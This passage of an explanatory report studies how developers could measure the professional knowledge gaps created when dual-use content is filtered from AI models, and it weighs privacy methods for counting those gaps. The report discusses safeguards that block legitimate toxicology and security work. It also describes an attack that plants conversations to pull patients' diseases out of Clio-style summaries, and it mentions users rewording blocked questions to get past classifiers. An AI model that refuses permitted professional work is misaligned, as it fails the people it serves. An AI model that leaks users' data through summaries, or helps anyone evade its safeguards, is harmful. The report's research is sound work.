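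The analyst can't simply replay a whole conversation, because the toxicologist's second message responded to the first answer she received and may make no sense after a different one. Instead, the analyst can give both models the conversation up to the question that needs the removed knowledge and grade only their next answer. This misses any later recovery, such as a good answer after the user corrects the model.

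Toxicologists then grade the answers in random order without being told which model wrote them, because a grader who expects the filtered model to be ignorant will look harder for its mistakes. This blinding may be imperfect, since the filtered model's answers might be recognizably vaguer. The graders should also note whether a bad answer expressed uncertainty or was confidently wrong, because confident errors could harm a patient. With two graders for each answer and ten minutes per grading, the 60 invented conversations would take about 40 hours of their time.

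The results might look like this.

| All figures invented | Filtered model answers well | Filtered model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model answers well | 8 | 32 |
| Unfiltered model fails | 2 | 18 |

The filtered model fails 50 times, but in 18 of those cases the unfiltered model fails too, so missing knowledge is probably not the main cause. In two conversations, only the filtered model gives a good answer. Filtering is unlikely to have taught it anything, so these are presumably luck, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If luck favours both models equally often, about two of the 32 cases in the opposite corner are luck as well. The estimate subtracts them:

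$$\hat{s}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{32 - 2}{60} = 50\%$$

Here $b$ is the number of conversations in which only the unfiltered model answered well, $c$ is the number in which only the filtered model did, and $n$ is the total. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%. Running each query several times would reduce the uncertainty from random variation in the models' answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 60 questions. Wintermute and colleagues ran each task three times, and *ABC-Bench* ran each ten times.

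A developer could add a third set of answers, from the unfiltered model with its safeguards on. Comparing these with the same model's answers without safeguards would show how much refusals and blocks reduce the help the same toxicologists get. Anthropic has already published such a comparison for coding. It reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and that Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. paddo points out that these tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A user who looked only at the scores might have concluded that Fable 5.1 had less knowledge.

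A developer with records from an unfiltered chat model can use replay to estimate the number of gaps before deciding whether to filter. The main practical obstacle is that experts have to read professionals' real questions, so the developer would need users' permission or another arrangement that its privacy rules allow.

### How web search can mask a gap

A filtered model with web search may find the knowledge it never learned, and the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that it could use what it finds. If the model looks up the snake toxin and explains it correctly to the toxicologist, the missing training data does not count as a gap under the definition of $G$, because the answer did not fail.

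The replay should therefore run once with search and once without. Suppose search fixed 18 of the 30 invented failures. The gap share would fall from 50% to 20%, and the estimate for the million conversations would fall from 30 gaps to 12. The lower figure describes what users experience today, and the higher one what they would experience if they turned search off, worked on a hospital system without it, or asked about something the open web doesn't explain.

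It would be better to let each model search an archived copy of the web for itself than to give both the same saved pages. Shared pages would hide part of the problem, because a model has to know enough to search for the right thing. One that has never encountered the name of a toxin family may type in a vague description and find a page for hikers, while the unfiltered model goes straight to the relevant review article. The search should use an archive because a paper that appeared after the original conversation could make both models look better than they were.

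Search can also cause missing knowledge to be recorded as a block. Anthropic's classifiers check search results as well as the user's message, so a page about toxins could trigger a fallback even if the question alone would not have. The record would then show that a safeguard was triggered, but not that the model searched because it lacked the information to answer. To find these cases, the developer would have to log whether each fallback came before or after a search.

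## How privacy rules hide small professional groups

Suppose the analyst in the invented example has counted 200 conversations from toxicologists, of which 60 need the removed knowledge and 30 fail for lack of it. Sharing these counts is riskier than sharing counts for students or programmers, because a category narrow enough to help design a filter, such as research on marine toxins, may cover only a few laboratories that anyone in the field could name.

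Developers usually protect small groups by withholding counts below a minimum size, and some also add random noise. The effect of both methods depends on how many conversations a group has, so they barely change a count of a million programmers but can hide a count of 30 failures.

### When a count identifies someone

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, shows in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) how totals can expose the members of a small group. In one example, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report adds that there are six engineers, and that the five on one team earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. In another example, a manager sees only how many members of a team chose each answer in a survey. If everyone took part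 and nobody rated the company's culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that each member has a middling or poor opinion of it.

Usage counts can reveal private information in the same way. Suppose a table showed that safety classifiers had blocked every conversation about growing a certain rare animal virus. If only one laboratory works on that virus, its rivals would learn that its staff had asked about a sensitive technique.

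The draft guidelines set three tests for anonymous data. The first, No Record Isolation, requires that no combination of attributes in the data be unique to one person. A table of toxicologists by speciality and country would fail if one cell described a single person. The second, No Linkage, concerns whether someone could match the data to other information about the same people. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that a match counts even if it is probable rather than certain. The third, No Inference, rules out specific, meaningful conclusions about an individual. It still permits the finding that toxicologists often ask about antivenom, even if a reader then guesses that a particular toxicologist does, because that guess relies on knowledge of the whole profession.

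Data that meet all three tests fall outside the EU's data protection law. If data fail one, the developer has to check whether the failure would let somebody single out a person. Whether data are anonymous can depend on who reads them, so a table might be anonymous to the public and still be personal data for the developer, which holds the accounts behind it. The consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final tests may differ.

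Anthropic uses the three tests in its threat model, a written account of the privacy attacks it wants to prevent. It also tries to stop a release from linking a recognisable organisation to something that isn't public, which the EDPB's tests do not directly cover because they protect people. This matters a lot for security staff and virologists, whose employers often have more to keep secret than they do themselves. Anthropic sets no minimum number of candidates because the harm depends on the subject. Probably nobody would be hurt if a question about antivenom could be traced to a group of twenty toxicologists, but learning that one of twenty hospitals had asked about an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker.

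### What a minimum size hides

A minimum cluster size is one of Clio's four layers of privacy protection, and other developers use one too. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of image generation, dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. The next table applies that minimum and a stricter one to the toxicologists.

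| Conversations per million (all figures invented) | Count | Minimum of 50 | Minimum of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From toxicologists | 200 | Released | Released |
| Needing the removed knowledge | 60 | Released | Withheld |
| Failing for lack of it | 30 | Withheld | Withheld |

A minimum of 50 conversations hides the 30 failures, which the developer wanted to know about. A minimum based on accounts instead of conversations could hide more. If the 60 conversations that needed the knowledge came from 40 accounts, a minimum of 50 accounts would hide the count of 60 as well.

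A withheld count means there were between 0 and 49 failures per million conversations. That range might be enough for a developer that only wanted to know whether gaps were common, but it would be wrong to record the missing number as zero.

Readers can sometimes recover a withheld count by subtraction. If the developer reported that toxicologists had 200 conversations and that 170 of them had no gap, anyone could work out that the other 30 did. Anthropic accepts this risk in its own releases unless the recovered number leads to one of the harms it wants to prevent. That seems reasonable for 30 conversations spread across a profession, but less so if all the toxicologists worked for one network of poison centres. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold a second number or round both of the released ones.

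A larger sample is a better remedy. At the invented rate, 1.67 million conversations would contain 50 gaps on average, but about half of such samples would by chance fall below the minimum of 50, and their counts would not be published. The other half would have counts of 50 or more, so the published figures would be too high on average. With about 2.2 million conversations, the count would reach the minimum nearly every time, and this bias would almost disappear.

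### How well informal protections hold up

Thresholds, the removal of names and automated review are informal protections. They make exposure less likely, but nobody can prove a limit on how much a release reveals. Tamkin and colleagues argue that Clio achieves a high level of privacy by combining several such protections. Three later studies tested protections of this kind, each against a different threat.

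The simplest privacy threat is a summary that repeats what a user typed. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and then clustered them. When the summaries quoted sample conversations, they leaked planted strings from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and removed text that looked like an identifier. This stopped the leaks but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

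The first result is weak evidence about Clio because the quoting was deliberate, whereas Clio's model is instructed to leave out identifying details. The clean second result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter included patterns written to match the planted strings. The loss of 22 clusters matters more for a small profession. Those clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, so they were mostly small, and a rare speciality would be in a small cluster.

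In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied a more determined attacker, who knows a few facts about somebody, plants conversations in the data and reads the released summaries. They ran a local copy of Clio on about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and added synthetic medical chats as targets. With the most vulnerable of four model families, the attacker extracted the patient's disease from 65% of the targets and was almost always right when naming one. In a related test, Clio's automated privacy reviewer caught none of the 163 clusters that exposed a disease.

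The rate was much lower under more realistic conditions. With Claude models and an attacker who knew more about each patient, the rate fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 2% among 100,000. That 2% is two of the 100 targets, so the rate for a real sample is uncertain but probably not zero.

The third test used real data. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify someone from the clusters in its 2026 pilot with outside researchers. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

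These results are compatible, because the Imperial team worked from finished clusters and could not plant conversations. The dispute is over whether planting is a realistic threat. Anthropic considers it possible but far too difficult to be worth an attacker's effort. It publishes a sample's dates only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample of very heavy traffic, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

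Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the tool to outside researchers weakens this defence, because a researcher or an acquaintance could know a study's design in advance. They add that malicious users already send AI services very large numbers of conversations. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the one that seems most likely today. When they reported the weakness to Anthropic before publishing, the company acknowledged the risk and described some defences it was exploring.

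Random sampling is Anthropic's best argument, at least when the target is a single conversation. If a service had 100 million conversations in the period and the developer sampled 250,000, each conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of selection, whatever the attacker did. The argument is weaker for an organisation, because a laboratory with 400 conversations in that period would have about a 63% chance of having at least one sampled.

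A small profession may also be exposed without any attack. Anthropic does not count the link to the open-source project as a privacy violation, because many unrelated people use that project and the link identified none of them. But only one laboratory might use an unusual method for purifying a toxin, and a description that kept the method's wording would identify that laboratory.

In response to the Imperial audit, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums "substantially", change how it generates descriptions and test future releases with the auditors' linking method. It has not said how high the minimums will be. If the new minimum were 500 (an invented figure), the developer would need a sample of about 18 million conversations for the toxicologists' gaps, at 30 per million, to clear it reliably. Screening that many would cost about $6,000 at the 2024 prices Tamkin and colleagues used, so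 the obstacle would be getting permission to process that much data, not the expense.

### Differential privacy and the size of the noise

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on assumptions about what an attacker knows. It compares what an analysis would release with and without a particular conversation in the data. The EDPB suggests a similar comparison for its No Inference test, in which the assessor removes a person's records and checks whether the conclusion still follows.

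Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, and let $M$ be an analysis that includes some randomness. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set $E$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. One conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and at most 4% more likely when $\varepsilon$ is 0.04. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails, and researchers often set it to one in a million or less.

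To release a count this way, the developer can add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values rare. If each person contributes at most one conversation, the standard deviation of this noise is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$. The next table shows how the noise affects the count of the 30 invented failures.

| $\varepsilon$ | Standard deviation of the noise | Range of the released count, 95% of the time |
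|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 27 to 33 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0 to 60 |
| 0.04 | 35 | −45 to 105 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise hardly matters. If a random sample contains 30 failures on average, sampling alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 5.5, and the noise raises that to 5.7. At $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the noise makes the count useless, and the developer could easily publish a negative number of failures.

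The noise doesn't grow with the count. At the same rate, 100 million conversations would contain 3,000 gaps, and a standard deviation of 35 would be an error of about 1%. A developer can therefore have very strong privacy if it analyses enough conversations.

Differential privacy also doesn't require a minimum group size when the categories are fixed in advance. A threshold of 50 would withhold the count of 30 failures, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ the developer could release it as "about 30". The developer could still apply a minimum as an extra precaution.

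Each further release weakens the privacy guarantee, because $\varepsilon$ adds up over every count that the same conversation can affect. A developer that published separate counts of the toxicologists' 200 conversations, the 60 that need the knowledge and the 30 that fail would have to split its privacy budget among the three. If it divided a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 equally, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of 4.2.

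The developer can avoid dividing $\varepsilon$ among the counts by using categories that don't overlap. It could count 140 conversations that don't need the removed knowledge, 30 that need it and go well, and 30 that need it and fail. Each conversation then affects only one count, so every count can use the full $\varepsilon$ of 1. Adding the last two counts gives the number of conversations that need the knowledge, and the noise in that total has a standard deviation of only 2.

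### People with many conversations

All these figures hold only if each person has one conversation in the data. A toxicologist who uses a chat model every day may have dozens, and a guarantee for each conversation protects the toxicologist much less. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) explains that a limit of $\varepsilon$ for one record becomes $C\varepsilon$ for a person with $C$ records. With 20 conversations and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each, the limit for the person is 20, which is almost no protection.

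To protect the person instead, the developer has to cap how many conversations each person can contribute and multiply the noise by that cap. With a cap of 5 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 7. A low cap keeps the noise small but discards real data, and *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that this can bias the result considerably. If one toxicologist accounted for 12 of the 30 failures, the cap would remove seven of them, and the released count would be around 23. Professionals who rely on a model are probably among its heaviest users, so the bias would tend to understate their needs.

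A cap also requires the developer to know which conversations belong to the same person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* describes this as a conflict with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should keep no more personal data than it needs. For its public data series, OpenAI unlinks each message from the user's account, so a developer with a similar process would have to apply the cap before unlinking the messages.

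Counting accounts instead of conversations would avoid much of the problem. If the developer counted the accounts that met at least one gap, each account could add at most 1 to the total, and the noise would go back to 1.4. This would measure the number of people affected, which is useful but isn't $G$. Someone with two accounts would also get weaker protection than the stated $\varepsilon$.

Protecting a laboratory is harder still. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that the same methods can protect groups of users or whole organisations. If the developer counted at most 20 conversations from each laboratory, the noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ would have a standard deviation of 28, almost as large as the count of failures. The developer would also have to know where each user works, which it seldom does for personal accounts.

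Repeated releases raise the same issue. A developer might count toxicologists' failures every month to see what happened after it introduced a filter. Each conversation falls in one month, so a guarantee for single conversations would not weaken. But a toxicologist who used the model all year could affect all 12 monthly counts, and a guarantee for that person would have to cover all of them.

### Urania and its use at Google

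Adding noise to an open-ended description is harder than adding it to a count. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) designed a system at Google that produces descriptions like Clio's with a guarantee of differential privacy. Like Clio, the system first summarises and embeds each conversation. It then uses a private version of k-means to choose cluster centres with enough randomness that no single conversation can influence them much, and assigns every conversation to the nearest centre.

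Urania next counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the count and skips any cluster whose noisy count is below a threshold. In each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a prepared list. Urania tallies the keywords, adds noise to the tallies and keeps the most common keywords. A model then writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone. Because it isn't given the hypothetical toxicologist's conversation, it cannot repeat the name of her hospital.

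The guarantee for the whole system is the sum of its parts:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{clusters}} + \varepsilon_{\text{keywords}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sizes}}$$

Liu and colleagues measured this effect on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of conversations. As they tightened privacy, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and Urania's coverage of the topics found by a similar system without formal privacy fell from 0.723 to 0.078. In the first step, Urania lost only 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic coverage, which suggests that some kinds of conversation disappear early. Liu and colleagues could not tell which kinds, but rare specialities are an obvious possibility.

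Even the strictest of these settings was fairly loose. The $\varepsilon$ values of its steps, including the one that builds the keyword list, add up to about 5, at which one conversation can make a result almost 150 times as likely. Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania with an $\varepsilon$ of 25, which is a very weak formal guarantee. The noise still helped a lot. The attacker's claims were right between 15% and 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with every time against Clio.

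The keyword list also makes toxicologists harder to count. Liu and colleagues' lists had about 200 words to cover every subject people discuss. A list that short might include "medicine" but probably not "antivenom". Noise can also push an empty cluster over the threshold. Urania then gives it random keywords, so a small cluster about toxins might describe conversations that never took place.

Google researchers have since developed *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a system that avoids embeddings. A model proposes categories from keywords whose counts stay high after noise is added. The system then sorts the conversations into those categories and releases noisy counts. If the privacy setting is so strict that no keywords survive, the model suggests categories from its general knowledge. As privacy tightens, CALLIOPE's results become less specific, whereas Urania's clusters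 start to break down. But rare keywords still disappear, and the guarantee still covers single conversations. The paper leaves protecting all of a person's conversations together to future work.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues' study of image generation shows that Urania can work at large scale. They analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026, grouped them into roughly 800 clusters and asked 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation. No researcher looked at an image or a prompt. The team reports a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04 across all their statistics, with $\delta = 0$ and a single conversation as the unit of protection.

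At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with the noise calculation. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.04 spent on one count gives a standard deviation of 35, and spreading it over 21 questions would make the noise far larger, enough to drown a cluster of 50 conversations. The likely explanation is random sampling. If a conversation probably wasn't in the sample at all, the results reveal less about it. When each conversation has a probability $q$ of selection and the analysis of the sample satisfies $\varepsilon_s$, the guarantee for the full set of conversations is

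$$\varepsilon = \ln\left(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon_s} - 1)\right)$$

Suppose the invented million conversations are a random 1% of 100 million. An $\varepsilon_s$ of 1.6 within the sample then gives an overall $\varepsilon$ of about 0.04, and the noise added to the 30 failures would have a standard deviation of 0.9. A published $\varepsilon$ of 0.04 can therefore mean noise with a standard deviation of 35 or of less than 1, depending on the sampling rate.

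Tucker-Ray and colleagues say they sampled conversations at random, but their account of the budget gives neither the sampling rate nor the amount of noise, so readers cannot convert the 0.04 into an error for any of the published percentages. The $\delta$ of zero is also puzzling, because Urania's published guarantee includes a small $\delta$ from the clustering step. Google may have used a different version or accounted for the clustering separately. A developer that published a count of toxicologists' gaps should state all these details, because readers would need them to calculate error bars.

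### Why fixed tallies suit this task better

A free-text cluster description can carry over a phrase, a method or the name of a tool from what a user typed, and the developer has to trust a model to remove it. A fixed tally only counts answers to a question the analyst wrote beforehand, so it cannot repeat a user's words. Annamalai and colleagues accept that predefined labels, such as those OpenAI uses, give an attacker less to exploit than Clio's open-ended summaries.

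They also point out that fixed labels like OpenAI's can still carry privacy risks. OpenAI uses five classifiers, with up to 333 labels each, and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. With so many labels, a rare conversation may have a combination that no other conversation shares. An attacker could also add users to a small group until it passed the minimum. The developer can reduce both risks by publishing few combinations of labels. In the invented example, the developer needs to record the field, the profession, whether the removed knowledge was needed, and the outcome. Adding country, language and speciality would split 30 failures into groups of one or two.

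Fixed questions also make better use of the privacy budget. The analyst writes them without looking at users' data, so the categories use none of the budget and all of $\varepsilon$ can go to the counts. Urania uses part of its budget to find clusters and part to describe them, and still loses many of the rare ones. A developer that wants clusters to help draft the questions can make them from a public or donated dataset, without releasing descriptions of its own users' conversations.

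The main weakness of private tallies is that labeling errors are hard to find. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not have people check Urania's answers against the conversations, so they treat their results as "directional" and not necessarily precise. That may be enough to rank features of image prompts, but not to count toxicologists. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.04$, without the benefit of sampling, noise in the number of flagged conversations would give the corrected estimate a standard deviation of about 39 per million, while a 0.02-point error in the assumed specificity would shift the estimate by 222 per million.

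## Getting access, and the users whose conversations are missing

Only a developer can tally its users' conversations, so an outside researcher needs its cooperation and has to work without any data it withholds. Even for analysts inside the company, the stored conversations are an incomplete record of what professionals need. Many security staff and scientists probably use business accounts, which the best-known studies leave out. Others run downloaded models whose developers receive no records, and some have stopped asking questions they expect the model to block.

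### How Anthropic's 2026 pilot worked

Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's users: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. It already had a relationship with each group and trusted them to cope with a rough first version. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

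The partnerships began in February 2026 with contracts that limited Anthropic's review to four grounds for objection: users' privacy, information that might help people break the usage policies, the company's confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic.

Each group submitted a proposal with the questions it wanted Claude to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's researchers helped with the wording, and the groups tried the questions on WildChat, which turned out to represent Claude's traffic poorly. After a final revision, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams checked the questions, and its staff ran them on real conversations from April and May. No outsider read a conversation or ran a query directly. Stanford and Oxford each received results for about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR received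 results for about 250,000 from Claude Code.

Before releasing the results, staff read every cluster's name and description, and removed or redacted a few.

| Group | Clusters removed or redacted | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These percentages cover only open-ended clusters, and the Oxford figures leave out the facet that Anthropic withheld entirely. Anthropic gave the groups a brief reason for each change. The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft. Anthropic checked the drafts for accuracy and asked for some corrections to how they described its tool.

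Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and it hasn't decided how far to expand the programme. Researchers who want access can fill in a form. A team that wanted to count toxicologists would compete for a small number of places and would have to get its questions nearly right the first time.

### What those rules would do to a study of dual-use queries

Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse. It withheld details only where a cluster showed how users had got around its safeguards, as opposed to what they had attempted. Withholding these details has little effect on most studies, but it would remove some of the best evidence about professionals. A virologist who rewords a blocked question until it goes through has got around a safeguard, and a reviewer who sees only a cluster description can't tell that she had a legitimate reason.

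Even small percentages matter when the group is this rare. Stanford's 4.28% would be about 10,700 conversations out of 250,000. At the invented rates, a sample of that size contains 50 conversations from toxicologists and 15 that need the removed knowledge. All 15 could be in the redacted clusters without anyone outside the company noticing.

The wording of the questions could also cause problems. To measure $s_{\text{need}}$, the question given to Claude would have to list the topics the filter removed, and Anthropic publishes each study's questions with its results. A precise list would show readers which knowledge the developer considers most dangerous and how the filter works. Anthropic could object that the list would help people break its policies or that it is confidential. The researchers might have to use a vague category such as "how toxins act", which would include plenty that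 a filter leaves in.

Fixed tallies would avoid part of this problem, because nobody could learn from a count of 15 how to get past a classifier. The researchers could also ask the developer to agree in advance on which categories it might withhold, and to report how many conversations each withheld category contained. If five of the 15 were in a withheld category with other people's conversations, the researchers would at least know how many conversations the missing five were among.

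### What other developers offer

OpenAI started a programme for outside researchers in June 2026. In its request for proposals for the Economic Research Exchange, OpenAI (2026) offers each project a grant of $25,000, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement, but says it will not share conversation data under any circumstances. Visiting researchers do the analysis themselves, whereas Anthropic's staff ran every query in the pilot.

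OpenAI has more influence over publication. Researchers keep independence in design and analysis, but they share intermediate findings and coordinate publication with OpenAI to ensure, among other things, "appropriate context". This standard is looser than Anthropic's four grounds for review, which might matter if a study found that a safety measure greatly hindered virologists' work. The programme's priorities are economic but include scientific research and how knowledge spreads, so a study of professional demand could fit.

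Microsoft's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of its Bing Copilot conversations, reports only coarse figures that combine more than 200 users. If outsiders had to follow the same rule, they could not report figures for the 200 invented conversations from toxicologists, because those would come from at most 200 users.

Commercial secrecy also affects $N$, the first factor of $G$. The pilot groups learned how many of the sampled conversations fell into each cluster. An outsider can convert such a count to a rate per million, but needs the service's total traffic to calculate the number of gaps. Companies choose when to release that total, and it seldom covers the same month and plans as the sample. An outside study would therefore probably have to report a rate and let the developer multiply it by the total traffic.

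### Accounts outside the sample

All the conversations in the pilot came from people on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and included Claude Code users only if they had agreed to let the company train on their data. A hospital toxicologist who uses her employer's account would not have been in the sample. Anthropic's Economic Index covers API traffic, so the exclusion was not technically necessary.

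OpenAI's public series has the same limit. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and omits enterprise use and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses. *Enterprise signals*, a separate OpenAI publication, covers business customers and compares job functions using more than 10 million messages. But it reports on functions such as sales, recruiting and engineering, and on industries as broad as health care. Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens in June 2026, so a sample of business chats would miss most of the text the models generate for these customers.

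Some invented figures show how much the missing accounts could matter. Suppose that a fifth of all conversations come from business accounts, and that toxicologists are three times as common there as among consumers. If a consumer sample gives 200 toxicologists' conversations per million, the rate across the whole service is

$$0.8 \times 200 + 0.2 \times 600 = 280$$

The consumer sample would underestimate the true rate by more than a quarter. The error could be much larger for penetration testers, whose clients would not want them to paste network details into a personal account.

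A developer has no conversations to sample from customers with zero-retention contracts, because it deletes their prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises this to eligible API customers. Anthropic instead required business customers to accept 30 days' retention if they wanted its strongest models, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since told some organisations that they may use Fable with zero retention. Hospitals and security firms have good reason to ask for such terms.

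OpenAI is testing a system that looks for misuse across several of a customer's requests and reports only a narrow safety signal. The customer has to keep the data in storage it controls. A developer could count professional needs in a similar way, using a classifier that labels each request against the fixed questions as the model handles it and reports only the tally. However, the developer could not check the labels against the text afterwards or replay the queries, and customers who insist on zero retention might refuse to take part.

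### Verification programmes as a source of users

Verification programmes check their members' professions and give them a less restricted model, so safeguards block fewer of their questions. Their records should therefore give a better estimate of $s_{\text{need}}$ than ordinary traffic does.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 6, 2026. Defense Access is for work such as malware analysis and incident response, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and requires proof such as security certifications or a redacted test report. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids. An organisation can have up to 75 people in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier.

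The two upper tiers are open only to Enterprise and API customers, whom the pilot excluded. A study with the pilot's rules would therefore contain none of the conversations that Anthropic's verified penetration testers have through the programme. Anthropic does keep records for most of these testers, because members must accept data retention unless they have an exemption. Anthropic says it retains the data to monitor misuse, and customers might object if it used the same records for research.

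Membership is least reliable for identifying security staff in the lowest tier, because Defense Access on a Team plan covers every user in the organisation. In the upper tiers, an administrator assigns access only to the named team.

The applications could be as useful as the conversations. Applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude, and anyone who wants Specialized Access must list the activities they cannot carry out in the Red Team tier. In these lists, verified professionals directly state their unmet needs. The lists cover blocked requests rather than missing knowledge, but a developer considering a filter could check how many of the activities depend on material the filter would remove. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the intended two weeks because of high demand, but it has not published the number of applications.

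Virologists and toxicologists need other programmes, because this one leaves the biology safeguards in place. OpenAI has a biology programme that accepts only organisations. On its application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants are asked for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Permitted uses include vaccine development, public-health work and biosafety. In a help page on its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". That programme is for selected institutions with service agreements, which apply through an account representative. A university virology department might be able to apply this way, but a two-person company developing antivenoms may not have a representative.

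### Downloadable models

Filtering is most attractive for models that anyone can download, because users can remove safety classifiers but cannot easily restore knowledge that was never in the model. O'Brien and colleagues designed the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for such models. Without usage records, a developer may still know how many times a model was downloaded, but one download can serve a curious student for an afternoon or a whole hospital for years.

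Records may still exist on the machines where the models run. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes an assistant that a hospital runs on its own premises. The hospital could report that 1,028 staff had 14,910 conversations in five months and that 36.8% of the interactions involved finding information. A developer could ask such institutions to run a standard set of questions over their own logs and send back the counts. Only institutions that keep logs and are willing to share results would take part, so the developer would learn little about individuals who run a model on a laptop.

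The alternative is to apply rates from a hosted chat service to the users of a downloaded model. This could easily underestimate the need for dual-use knowledge, because people often run a model locally to keep data confidential, and toxicologists with patient data or analysts with captured malware need confidentiality more than most people. It could also overestimate the need if most copies are used for routine work such as sorting documents. For this reason alone, an estimate for downloadable models should give a wide range.

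### How shops and airlines estimate unseen demand

Suppose a baker makes 40 loaves and sells the last one at noon. The till records 40 sales, but more customers may have come in the afternoon and left with nothing. Statisticians call such a record censored, because it gives only a minimum for demand. If half of sales normally come before noon on days when bread is left over, the baker can estimate that about 80 people wanted a loaf.

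With records for many days, a shop can use a more general method. It assumes that daily demand $D$ follows some distribution with an unknown average $\theta$, then looks for the $\theta$ that makes the whole record most likely:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i \,\in\, \text{stock left}} \Pr\nolimits_\theta(D = d_i) \times \prod_{j \,\in\, \text{sold out}} \Pr\nolimits_\theta(D \ge c_j)$$

On a day with stock left over, the sales $d_i$ equal the demand. On a day when the shop sold out, we know only that demand was at least the stock $c_j$, so the formula uses the probability of demand at or above that level. Averaging the sales figures would underestimate demand, because it would treat sales on sold-out days as the full demand.

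Airlines have the same problem when they close a cheap fare after 30 bookings, because their records don't show how many more people wanted it. A common correction, which airlines call unconstraining, starts with a guess at average demand. For each flight where the fare closed, the analyst replaces the 30 recorded bookings with the expected demand given that it was at least 30, then recalculates the average and repeats until it barely changes. The airline must also avoid double-counting passengers who miss the cheap fare and buy a more expensive one.

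When a fallback model answers the toxicologist's question, she is like a passenger who buys a more expensive fare because the cheaper one is unavailable. If she takes the question to a rival company, she is like a passenger lost to another airline. A baker who sells out knows when the shelf emptied and can compare that day with others, but a toxicologist who has learned that the model blocks questions about toxins may never type one, so the record contains neither a question nor a block. The first few questions she tried would be the closest equivalent to the baker's morning sales, but only if the developer still has them.

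### Using a dated change in safeguards

A developer can look for hidden demand by watching what happens after it relaxes a restriction. The August 2026 update to Fable 5 had a clear date, but virology and toxicology requests continued to fall back, so the developer could learn little about those professions from it. The developer could learn whether people had been avoiding the subjects that were released. If questions about symptoms and lab results kept rising for weeks after the update, users had probably been holding back, and the length of the rise would show how long they took to notice the change.

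The October changes to the Cyber Verification Program are more promising for security work. Because of the backlog, some organisations wait longer than others for Anthropic's approval, for reasons that may have little to do with their work. An analyst could compare the questions asked by teams that had just received Red Team Access with those asked by similar teams still waiting. Anthropic gives suitable applicants Defense Access while they wait, so the comparison would measure only the extra demand that appears when teams get the higher tier.

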